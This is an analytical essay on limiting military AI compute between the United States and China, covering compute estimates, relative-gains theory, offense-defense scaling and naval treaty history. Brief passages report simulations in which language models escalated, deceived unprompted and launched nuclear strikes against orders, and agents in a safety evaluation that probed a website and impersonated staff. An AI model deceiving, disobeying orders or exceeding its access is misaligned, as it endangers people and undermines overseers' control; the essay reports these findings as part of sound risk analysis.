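# Limiting military AI compute at the cost of a lead: absolute caps, parity and the limits of deterrence

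## What does a state give up, and gain, by limiting military compute?

A limit on military compute would be a form of arms control. States would agree to cap the computing power their armed forces and intelligence services can use for artificial intelligence, much as earlier agreements capped warships and nuclear missiles. All such agreements are difficult because the state in the lead has more to give up.

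Suppose one state holds ten units of compute for military use, its rival holds one, and they agree to a ceiling of one unit each. Their combined total falls from eleven units to two, which removes more than four-fifths of the computing power that might have gone into weapons and cyberattacks. The leader makes the entire reduction and ends up level with its rival. Whether the leader should sign depends on how it weighs the quantity of military compute in the world against its own relative standing, meaning its compute or capability measured against its rival's as a ratio or a share. At present the leader is the United States, the rival is China, and the real ratio is not far from ten to one.

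### What compute is, and why armed forces want it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, counted in chips or in operations performed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of the three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes more compute than any other part of development. Once trained, a model is often run in many copies at once. A state's compute therefore affects both how good a model it can produce and how many copies it can run.

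Arms controllers are drawn to compute because they can count it. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to withhold. Sastry and colleagues point out that large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of power, and that a small number of firms dominate the key steps in making those chips. They also warn that some specialised military systems need little compute, so a cap on compute would miss them.

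A plain count of chips means little because their power varies so much, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives the usual method, which is to divide the number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short numbers) a chip can in theory perform each second by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion. A chip with half that speed counts as half an H100.

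The standard conversion to H100-equivalents ignores memory, so it can understate how useful a chip is. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market, with slow arithmetic to satisfy American export rules but unusually fast access to memory. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, but *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, calls it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. An agreement that counted chips in H100-equivalents would let a state hold six or seven H20s in place of each H100, which would favor a state that mainly wanted to run models.

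Armed forces have several uses for large amounts of compute. Intelligence services can use models to read intercepted messages and sort satellite images in volumes that no staff of analysts could manage. Cyber units can run many copies of a model in parallel, some to find weaknesses in foreign networks and others to fix weaknesses in their own. Planners can test far more variants of a campaign, and weapons designers can replace some physical tests with simulation. Autonomous weapons need most of their compute beforehand, to train software that a modest onboard chip can then run. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* uses the People's Liberation Army's procurement documents as evidence of actual demand, treating them as the Chinese military's AI wish list.

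The value of a lead in compute depends on how the compute is used. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), by Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought, gives rough estimates. Research speeds up less than proportionally with extra chips. A leading American lab with about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research only 1.9 times as fast, given equally capable models. But a country with nine times the compute can run about nine times as many AI workers, which Parrack thinks is enough to set several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. If the United States had nine units of compute to China's one, and each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for everything else and China would have 0.5, a seventeenfold difference.

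Parrack's essay considers a slowdown in AI research that would not limit how much AI a country runs. It concludes that the United States can accept such a slowdown because it would keep its advantage in compute. Under an equal ceiling on military compute, the United States would have to give up part of that advantage. How much depends on what counts as military compute. The term covers compute that armed forces and intelligence services own, reserve or can use for military ends. The dispute is over "can use", because a commercial data centre can run a military model as readily as any other model.

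### A lower total without parity

An absolute cap limits how much compute a state may hold, regardless of how much its rival holds. The opening example sets the same cap for both sides, which produces parity (rough equality between rivals) in compute. Their capabilities could still differ, because a state with better algorithms or better-trained models would get more out of the same chips.

States could reach the same total in other ways. In a proportional cut, each side gives up the same fraction of its compute, so the ratio between them does not change. With a negotiated fixed ratio, the two sides bargain over what the ratio should be, and may settle between the present one and equality. The table applies each kind of limit to the same two states and the same final total.

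| Arrangement | Leader | Rival | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 to 1 |
| Proportional cut of 82% | 1.82 | 0.18 | 2 | 10 to 1 |
| Negotiated ratio of 3 to 1, total capped at 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 1 |

If the two sides agree on total military compute *T* and a ratio of *r* to 1, the leader holds *rT*/(*r* + 1) and the rival holds *T*/(*r* + 1). They can choose *T* and *r* separately. If the only aim were to reduce the world's military compute, a proportional cut to the same total would work as well as an equal ceiling, and the leader would keep its lead.

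A ratio alone does not reduce either side's compute. Holdings of 100 and 10 satisfy a ten-to-one rule just as well as holdings of 10 and 1. The United States has already debated such rules as export policy, which it can set without negotiating with China. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes that Washington sell chips to Chinese buyers only to the extent that the American advantage stays at perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. It also reports a stricter proposal from John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, to stop sales whenever the advantage falls below 10 to 1. Both proposals protect the American lead but let total compute grow. To turn either into arms control, the two governments would have to cap the total, and China would have to agree to its share.

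Parity comes into the negotiation because the trailing state must consent to the limit. Under the proportional cut in the table, that state scraps four-fifths of an already small stock and agrees in writing to remain at a tenth of its rival's strength. Without an agreement, it is still weaker but can hope to change that. A government that expects to catch up, or that cannot be seen to accept a lower rank, will refuse. The leader must then offer a better ratio, or parity if the trailing state will accept nothing less, or do without the limit.

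China might settle for less. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and will be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. A Chinese planner who believed that forecast could see some merit in a guaranteed tenth. But the forecast assumes that export controls hold and that Huawei finds no way round them, and Beijing would need a good deal of confidence in an American analysis to accept such a limit because of it.

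The trailing state also gives up growth under an equal ceiling, though it scraps no chips. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If military stocks grew at that pace, a ceiling at today's level would after two years hold each side to about a sixth of what it would otherwise have had. Limiting the rival's growth is much of the attraction for the leader, which loses nine units now in return for its rival never building more than one.

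The effect also depends on how high the cap is. With a cap of three units each, the leader in the example would have to cut its stock from ten units to three at once, while the rival, with one unit, could triple its own. The lead would immediately shrink to three to one, and it would disappear once the rival built up to the cap. A cap above ten units would constrain neither state until its stock reached that level.

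A cap on compute does not freeze military power, because algorithms improve, and so do aspects of chip performance that H100-equivalents don't measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Two states that fully complied with a ceiling in H100-equivalents could still field considerably more AI each year by replacing old chips with new ones.

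### The balance between the United States and China

Published estimates of the American advantage in compute range from about 3:1 to 12:1. They cover all national compute, both civilian and military, so they are only a rough guide to what a military balance might be.

Phillips-Robins and Tan gave a range of 9 to 1 to 12 to 1 in April 2026, weighting each country's chips by their effectiveness. The low figure, about 3 to 1, comes from *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by the Washington research institute CSIS. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips for AI work) at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because CSIS counted every chip equally and its Chinese total includes 1.9 million H20s and similar models, which amount to fewer than 300,000 H100-equivalents at ChinaTalk's conversion rate. CSIS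 itself says that the gap in compute is wider than the gap in chip numbers, and the weighted ratio is the better guide for any question about military strength.

More recent estimates fall at or a little below the bottom of the April range. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November, also gives the United States about seven times China's capacity. Parrack put the ratio at nine to one at the end of October. Because the methods differ, the difference from April is weak evidence of a Chinese recovery.

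Much of the uncertainty is about China's side of the ratio. ChinaTalk tried to add up every source of supply and reached a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | about 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | about 452,000 |
| Chips from Chinese makers | about 904,000 |
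| Chips abroad that Chinese firms use over the internet | about 1,026,000 |

The last row, rented chips, is the largest and least certain, and whether it belongs in the total depends on how China's compute is defined. ChinaTalk compared its total for China with a world stock of about 20 million. The rest of the world has about six times as much compute as China if the rented chips count as China's, and ten times as much if they don't. A general might well leave them out, because their foreign owners can cut off access in a crisis.

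Smuggling is also poorly understood. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. At the upper end, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

Estimates of yearly production show a much larger gap than estimates of the stock, and readers can easily mistake one for the other. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. That figure covers only the two companies' current output. China's stock also includes years of imports, so the national ratio is far below 25 to 1, though it could move toward that if imports and smuggling ended.

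CSIS raises a different objection, that national totals may not matter much because China needs only to gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. It says China already had enough to match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips. Later evidence makes this look optimistic. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. China may have larger, unidentified sites or may spread its training over several, but the known facilities do not support the idea that concentrating chips has cancelled the American advantage.

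The lag between the two countries' best models is a separate and much smaller quantity. Wang puts it at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end, and cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. Parrack mentions only a few months.

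Estimates of the lag vary partly because analysts define it differently. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level) from a forward-looking gap (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level). The two gaps differ in length if progress speeds up or slows down. The lag also varies by subject, and a Chinese model may match American ones in programming but trail them elsewhere. The blogger thinks that results from the Chinese model Kimi K3 have made the overall American lead less clear.

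At the recent rate of growth, a rival would need more than two years to close a seven- or ninefold gap in compute, even if the leader added none. Yet the American lead in models is only months, which suggests that the benefits of compute spread easily between countries. As Parrack notes, a rival can distil American models, steal their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or copy the methods behind them. An equal ceiling on military compute would remove the United States' large and durable lead in chips. Its lead in models would remain when the agreement was signed, but that lead is short and may not last.

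### Why deterrence enters the calculation

Under mutual deterrence, each side refrains from attack because the other could still inflict unacceptable damage in return. This made exact numbers less important between nuclear powers, since a state with fewer warheads could deter one with more if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. CSIS applies the idea to AI, saying that China, "much like nuclear deterrence", does not need parity. If that held for military AI, the choice in the opening example would be fairly easy. The leader would lose little security by coming down to its rival's level, and the rival would lose little by staying below. But AI may differ from nuclear weapons if one side could secretly advance until the other was unable to retaliate. Relative standing would then decide who was safe, and a lead that seems wasteful between nuclear powers would offer protection.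 In the example, a rival that hides one extra unit from a leader with ten narrows the lead from 10:1 to 5:1. Under an equal cap of one unit each, the same hidden unit gives the rival twice its opponent's compute.

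## When is a smaller total worth more than a larger share?

A leader that accepts the same cap as its rivals gives up its lead in return for a world with less military compute. International relations scholars argued over this kind of bargain in the late 1980s and early 1990s, in what they called the debate on relative and absolute gains. A state that cares only about absolute gains will sign any agreement that leaves it better off, while one that also cares about relative gains may reject such an agreement because its partner would gain more.

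### Why a state might refuse a good bargain

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that relative gains matter. The paper criticized liberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod, who accepted that no authority stands above states (a condition called anarchy) but thought that international institutions could still help them cooperate. Grieco replied that they had misunderstood the effects of anarchy, because a government that can call on nobody for help depends on its own strength and so keeps measuring it against everyone else's. Grieco calls states "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities" in a passage that an Open University course text reprints. The same text quotes the realist Kenneth Waltz, who held that even large gains for both sides will not bring them to cooperate while each fears how the other will use its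 added strength.

Much of this debate concerned trade and other economic dealings, where both partners can grow even if one grows faster. An equal ceiling on military compute is a harder case because the leader goes from having ten times as much as its rival to having the same amount, while both benefit from the lower chance of disaster. By Grieco's reasoning, the leader should refuse the ceiling.

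Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that if states seek relative gains, this impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less among more than two. A state with many rivals that rejects a deal with one of them protects its standing against that rival but loses ground to the others, who go on making deals. The United States and China together hold about four-fifths of the AI compute delivered since 2022, so military AI is unfortunately close to the two-state case, in which seeking relative gains does impede cooperation.

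In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) used a simple game-theoretic model to derive states' concern for relative gains from the constraints they face, above all how much they would lose by using force. Earlier writers had mostly traced this concern to what states want. If a state can attack a partner that has fallen behind and lose little by doing so, an uneven bargain may later lead to the weaker partner's defeat, and that partner is right to refuse it. Both sides can focus on absolute gains if each would lose more in a war than it could win, because neither could then turn an uneven gain into conquest.

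Grieco, Powell and Snidal returned to the question together in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* but did not settle it. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions had avoided the problem. For military compute, Powell's test is the most useful of the three approaches, though it gives a mixed answer. Invading a nuclear-armed rival would be ruinous whatever AI the invader had, but breaking into its networks is cheap, and states do it without starting wars. A lead can also benefit a state when nobody attacks. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states whose arms influence how they resolve disputed issues as well as whether they fight.

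### The security dilemma

A state may alarm its rival by building a lead even if it has no wish to exploit it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the standard account of this problem, explains that many steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy threatened every country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. An AI system that searches for flaws in software creates the same problem, because a state that finds a flaw in its own networks has often found a way into someone else's.

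Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compares three outcomes: Britain builds a railway alone, Russia builds one alone, or both build. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted. The memorandum still recommended building, because Britain would be much worse off if only Russia had a railway. Jervis points out that it never mentioned a fourth outcome, in which neither side builds. A ceiling on compute is an attempt to make that outcome possible.

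Jervis argues that states find mutual restraint easier when a state that keeps its word would not suffer badly if the other cheated. It can then wait for clear evidence before reacting. Opponents of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb thought the United States was in this position and would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic. Jervis thinks the best situation is one where being cheated does little harm but a complete breakdown of cooperation harms everyone greatly.

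If unlimited growth in military AI is dangerous, both sides have a lot to lose if an agreement on an equal ceiling breaks down. But the agreement also requires the leader to give up the surplus that let it tolerate cheating. Inspection can replace some of that margin by giving early warning. Jervis also suggests breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other defects at any one of them. A leader could apply this by coming down from ten units to one over several years.

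Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, is more pessimistic and finds that great powers always face the security dilemma and almost always compete. On that view, a government would accept parity only if it had no better way to be safe.

### A model of share and risk

A short formula can show what the leader would have to believe before signing. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Let the leader hold *m*₁ units of military compute and the rival *m*₂. The leader's payoff is:

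*U*₁ = *m*₁ʳ / (*m*₁ʳ + *m*₂ʳ) − *L* × *h*(*m*₁ + *m*₂)

The fraction is the leader's share of power, from 0 to 1. The exponent *r*, which is unrelated to the ratio in the previous section, sets how large a lead in power a given lead in compute produces. When *r* is 1, a state's share of power equals its share of compute. When *r* is lower, extra compute brings diminishing returns. The probability of a catastrophe, *h*, rises with the two sides' total compute, and *L* is the loss the catastrophe would cause. An *L* of 5 means the leader considers the catastrophe five times as bad as falling from complete dominance to no power.

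The leader gains by signing if the fall in *h*, multiplied by *L*, is greater than the share of power it gives up. In the 10-to-1 case with *r* = 1, an equal ceiling lowers the leader's share from 0.91 to 0.50. With *L* = 5, the ceiling must cut *h* by more than 0.41 ÷ 5, or about 8 percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *r*, and for an agreement that leaves the leader ahead by 3 to 1.

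| *r* | Leader's share at 10 to 1 | Cut in *h* needed for parity | Cut in *h* needed for 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 5.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 1 | 0.91 | 8.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 2 | 0.99 | 9.8 points | 1.8 points |

The leader gives up much less under a 3-to-1 agreement than under parity, especially when *r* is high, because a threefold lead then brings nearly as much power as a tenfold one.

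The choice of *L* matters more than the choice of *r*. If the catastrophe were as bad as a total loss of power (*L* = 1), *h* would have to fall by 41 points, and it is hard to imagine a limit on military compute doing that. At *L* = 50, a fall of less than one point would be enough. Two officials who agree on every fact about Chinese compute could still disagree about the treaty if one is thinking of a serious military accident and the other of human extinction.

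The comparison also assumes that the leader would otherwise keep its tenfold lead. If it expected the lead to shrink to 3 to 1 anyway, parity would reduce its share by 0.25, and a 5-point cut in *h* would offset that loss at *r* = 1.

A ceiling could lower *h* by 8 points if each unit of military compute carried an independent 1% chance of causing the catastrophe during the life of the agreement. Eleven units would then give a combined probability of 10.5% and two units 2.0%, a difference of 8.5 points, which is just enough. At 0.5% per unit, the difference is 4.4 points, too little for either *r* = 1 or *r* = 0.5. The risks may also not be independent. If all the units run copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, two units might be about as likely to cause the catastrophe as eleven, and the ceiling would barely lower *h*.

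### Does danger rise with the total?

The case for a ceiling depends on military AI becoming more dangerous as compute grows. There is a fair amount of evidence that military AI is dangerous, but much less that more compute makes it more dangerous.

Accidents are the most familiar worry. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes conflicting views on how speed affects them. Miles Brundage argues that rivalry leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety, that this is already visible in the commercial sector, and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. That is plausible, but a ceiling might not relieve the pressure to get ahead that causes the corner-cutting. Two states held to equal stocks could feel more pressure, because a small advantage would put one of them ahead. Sarah Kreps sees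 the greatest danger in a long, uncertain period before very capable AI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other. If she is right, a ceiling that prolonged this period could raise *h*.

Researchers have tested escalation more directly, though only in simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national decision-makers, with options from trade talks to nuclear attack. A separate model simulated the consequences of each move. All five players escalated, sometimes suddenly, although violent and nuclear actions were rare. Xu and colleagues later tested twelve newer models and found that some deceived without instruction and launched nuclear strikes against orders, and that better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

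Those models are now old, and the experiments, as Fujimoto and Benz describe them, compared different models rather than different amounts of compute. The results are a good reason to keep language models away from decisions to use force, but a state can do that however many chips it has. More compute might still speed up a crisis by letting AI on both sides act faster than officials can follow, but the experiments do not measure that.

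The link to quantity is stronger for loss of control, because more compute lets a state run more agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps), and people can supervise only so many. Agents sometimes overstep. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, lists three events in October 2026 in which agents in an outside safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. But most agents are civilian, and a military ceiling can reduce only the part of *h* that comes from military compute.

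More compute could also make a war more destructive, for instance by letting an army guide more drones or attack more networks at once. This may add little to the destruction nuclear powers can already inflict on each other. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects them to remain able to annihilate each other whatever AI they have. He worries more that AI will help small groups build weapons of mass destruction, which a limit on what armies own would do little to prevent.

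### The case for keeping a dominant power

A supporter of the American lead could reply that *h* depends on who holds the compute as well as how much there is, because a rival that expects to lose does not start a war. The leader can also spend its surplus on defence. Parrack estimates that it could set several AI defenders against each attacker. If parity made a catastrophic war 3 percentage points more likely, an equal ceiling would have to reduce other risks by about 11 percentage points instead of 8 to be worth signing.

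Researchers have long disagreed about whether dominance prevents war. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to trigger military disputes. Powell (1996) helps explain why. In Powell's account, the probability of war depends on the gap between the distribution of power and the existing distribution of benefits. A state that already has roughly what it could win by fighting would lose more from a war than it would gain. Peace is therefore possible between two equal states, or between a dominant state and a weak one, provided that each has about what its strength would bring it.

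An equal ceiling could open such a gap. It would take China from about a tenth of American military compute to parity, without changing territorial disputes such as the one over Taiwan. Beijing might then expect to gain more by using or threatening force than it gets from the present settlement. The effect would be smaller than the change in compute suggests, because compute is only one element of military power, but the leading state should still count it as a disadvantage of the ceiling.

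Jervis warns that a state made invulnerable by superior power can safely exploit other states, and that other states will arm in response. A lead that deters war for a time may therefore also increase total military AI compute.

### Equal cuts can change the balance of attack and defence

The formula treats power as a matter of ratios. If both sides cut by the same fraction, their shares stay the same, but their security can still change. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows why by keeping the ratio between attacker and defender fixed and examining what happens as both invest more.

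When both sides have few resources, the attacker can concentrate on places the defender has left uncovered. This advantage disappears once the defender has enough to cover everything. France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts along part of its eastern border, left the Belgian frontier open, and Germany went through Belgium in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. They use the term offensive-then-defensive scaling for the general pattern, in which growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. Cutting both sides' investment reverses this, so a defender that could cover everything can be left with gaps again.

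In their model of cyberattack, software contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes *D*. On average, the attacker holds *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N* flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws, that is 2.5 if both sides find five, none if both find all ten, and 0.9 if both find one. An equal cut from five to one therefore makes both sides safer, but an equal cut from ten to one makes both less safe.

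The same equation fits the 10-to-1 case if one unit of compute finds one flaw, both states run the same software, and each uses its findings for both attack and defence. In the table, a state's exposure is the expected number of flaws that its rival knows about and the state has not fixed.

| Flaws in the software | Leader's exposure at 10 to 1 | Rival's exposure at 10 to 1 | Each side's exposure at 1 to 1 |
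|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.99 |

If there are only ten flaws, the leader finds and fixes them all, and the ceiling takes away its complete safety. If there are a hundred, the leader's large effort covers only a tenth of them, so the ceiling barely raises its exposure and mainly reduces its ability to attack. Even a proportional cut of 82%, which keeps the leader's share at 0.91, would raise its exposure from 0 to 0.15 with ten flaws and lower it from 0.9 to 0.18 with a hundred.

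A leader therefore has the strongest defensive reason to keep its compute if it can find nearly all the flaws in its software. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this might eventually happen if automated tools found flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. They also noted that highly optimised tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. When they wrote, skilled people still found flaws that the tools missed. AI has since improved greatly for both attackers and defenders, and a state's systems include plenty of old code that nobody has checked.

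Physical weapons may behave differently. In a missile model that Garfinkel and Dafoe examine, the expected number of hits is proportional to the number of missiles if the ratio of interceptors to attacking missiles stays the same. If both sides cut their missiles and interceptors by nine-tenths, expected hits would also fall by nine-tenths. The effect of numbers is less clear for drone swarms. Defending drones might be able to fill the air around a target, but Garfinkel and Dafoe regard this as far from certain. A ceiling is therefore easier to justify if it mainly limits the AI that guides missiles than if it mainly limits the search for software flaws.

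Making attack harder does not always leave states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They fare worst when attackers have a middling advantage, because they must then arm heavily to deter each other, and any war is large. When attack is very easy, wars are more likely but tend to be shorter and less damaging. A compute cut that reduced attackers' advantage from very large to middling could therefore leave both states worse off.

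### A ceiling on chips is a loose ceiling on capability

All these calculations assume that a unit of compute keeps the same value. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold. It also cites work by Erol and colleagues, who found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of mathematics problems and only a 3.2-fold fall on another, so the rate can vary widely with the benchmark.

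Some of this decline would not help a state under a compute ceiling. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Cheaper chips help a state with a fixed budget, but a ceiling in H100-equivalents limits total chip performance, whatever the price. Dividing 13 by 1.49 to remove this effect leaves a gain of about 8.7-fold a year, or 3.4-fold if we start from the low estimate of fivefold. Better algorithms account for much of the remaining gain. Part of it, though, comes from faster memory, which the H100-equivalent measure misses, and from competition between sellers, which doesn't help an army that owns its chips.

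If these gains carried over to military work, a state could do the same work with a tenth of the compute after about 13 months at the higher rate, or 23 months at the lower. A blog analysis, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimates a much faster decline in the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached, with a median of 16-fold per year and a mean close to 60-fold. The gap between the median and the mean suggests that a few extreme cases greatly raise the mean.

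Falling costs help a follower more than a pioneer. Epoch AI finds that developers have increased training compute for frontier language models (the most capable of their time) fivefold a year since 2020. A strict ceiling would hold back an army that wanted to train such a model itself, but it would do much less to stop the army from running one that a civilian company had trained. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that openly available models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. As long as civilian training continues, a military ceiling limits how many copies of a model an army can run far more than how good the model is.

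These gains would also change the earlier risk illustration. Suppose the 1% chance applies to each unit's worth of today's output, efficiency improves 8.7-fold a year, and neither side adds chips.

| Time since signing | Risk without a ceiling | Risk with a ceiling of 1 each | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 10.5% | 2.0% | 8.5 points |
| One year | 62% | 16% | 46 points |
| Two years | over 99% | 78% | 22 points |
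| Three years | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | almost none |

The percentages are invented, and better safety methods could lower them. But if risk accumulates with capability, a fixed ceiling only delays it. The delay may still be valuable, since it gives researchers time to make the systems safer. The two governments would have to lower a ceiling of one unit to between 0.11 and 0.3 units after the first year to hold each side's capability at its original level. They would need to agree on the rate of progress before they could agree on the number.

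A leader with better algorithms gives up less under an equal ceiling. If it gets twice as much from each chip as its rival does, the ceiling reduces its effective advantage from 20:1 to 2:1. At *r* = 1 its share of power falls from 0.95 to 0.67, so with *L* = 5 it needs a cut in *h* of about 6 points instead of 8. A leader confident in its researchers would find equal compute easier to accept, as long as it could keep their methods from a rival that has so far stayed within months of it.

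## What happened when rivals limited earlier weapons by ratio or by total?

Over the past century, rival states have agreed to hold warships to a fixed ratio, missiles first to unequal and then to equal totals, and biological weapons to zero. But states mostly arm without any agreed limit. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling because two rivals that both cut back could keep the same balance of power and save money. They think fear of cheating does not fully explain it, since a government can prove it is complying by admitting the other side's inspectors, so they ask why governments so often refuse to do so.

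### When proof of compliance is dangerous

They answer that inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had stopped developing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. His palaces were big enough to hide such work, so inspectors had to search them. But he also lived there, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. Iraq obstructed inspectors at these sites, and American officials concluded that it had something to hide. The United States invaded in 2003, although Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996.

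Coe and Vaynman model the problem as a game between a state that might arm in secret and a state that watches it. In each period, secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state still detects the attempt with probability *τ*. *G* is the value of success to the cheat, compared with what it would get under punishment. *S* is what an agreement saves the two sides together, and *δ* is a discount on later payoffs. An agreement that relies on the watcher's own intelligence can hold if:

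*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the largest reward the watcher can offer for honesty, multiplied by the chance that a cheat would lose it. With invented values of 0.98 for *δ*, 0.1 for both *k* and *λ*, 2 for *S* and 10 for *G*, the watcher needs a 39% chance of detecting a failed attempt in each period. Doubling *G* raises the requirement to 94%, and so does doubling *λ* instead, which makes secret arming succeed sooner. Limiting a weapon that a state could build quickly and that would decide a war therefore requires almost perfect monitoring.

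Inspection can raise *τ*, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, the inspecting state learns so much that it does better to attack, or to build weapons that exploit the weaknesses it has seen. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they cannot make a deal.

Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement is always possible when inspectors would learn nothing of military value, even if a cheat could arm quickly and the other side would respond slowly. They reason that a breakout would leave the side watching for cheating no worse off than if it had never signed. But a leader that had scrapped nine of its ten units of compute would be worse off, because it would face the breakout with one unit instead of ten.

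Low limits are especially hard to monitor. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer watching than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance more under a ban. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks that small nuclear forces are also harder to monitor without compromising their security, presumably because an inspector who finds a few weapons may have found them all. A very low ceiling on compute could therefore require more inspection and make each inspection riskier.

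### Battleships at five to three

After the First World War, the United States had a chance to build the world's strongest navy. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 proposal would have added more than fifty major warships and taken the American fleet past Britain's. The navy's own advisers, the General Board, wanted somewhat less, with equality with Britain and a five-to-three lead over Japan at a very high level (Braisted, 1991, *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*). Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes kept the ratio but proposed that all three countries stop building at about half that level.

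The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), usually called the Washington Naval Treaty, set these limits for capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers:

| | General Board's proposal | Treaty limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,000,000 tons | 525,000 tons |
| Britain | 1,000,000 tons | 525,000 tons |
| Japan | 600,000 tons | 315,000 tons |
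| American margin over Japan | 400,000 tons | 210,000 tons |

Japan was inferior by the same ratio in both columns, but the lower total nearly halved the American margin. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that accepting limits would oblige the Americans to shrink a fleet that threatened Japan. A trailing state may therefore formally accept inferiority if it expects to lose a race otherwise.

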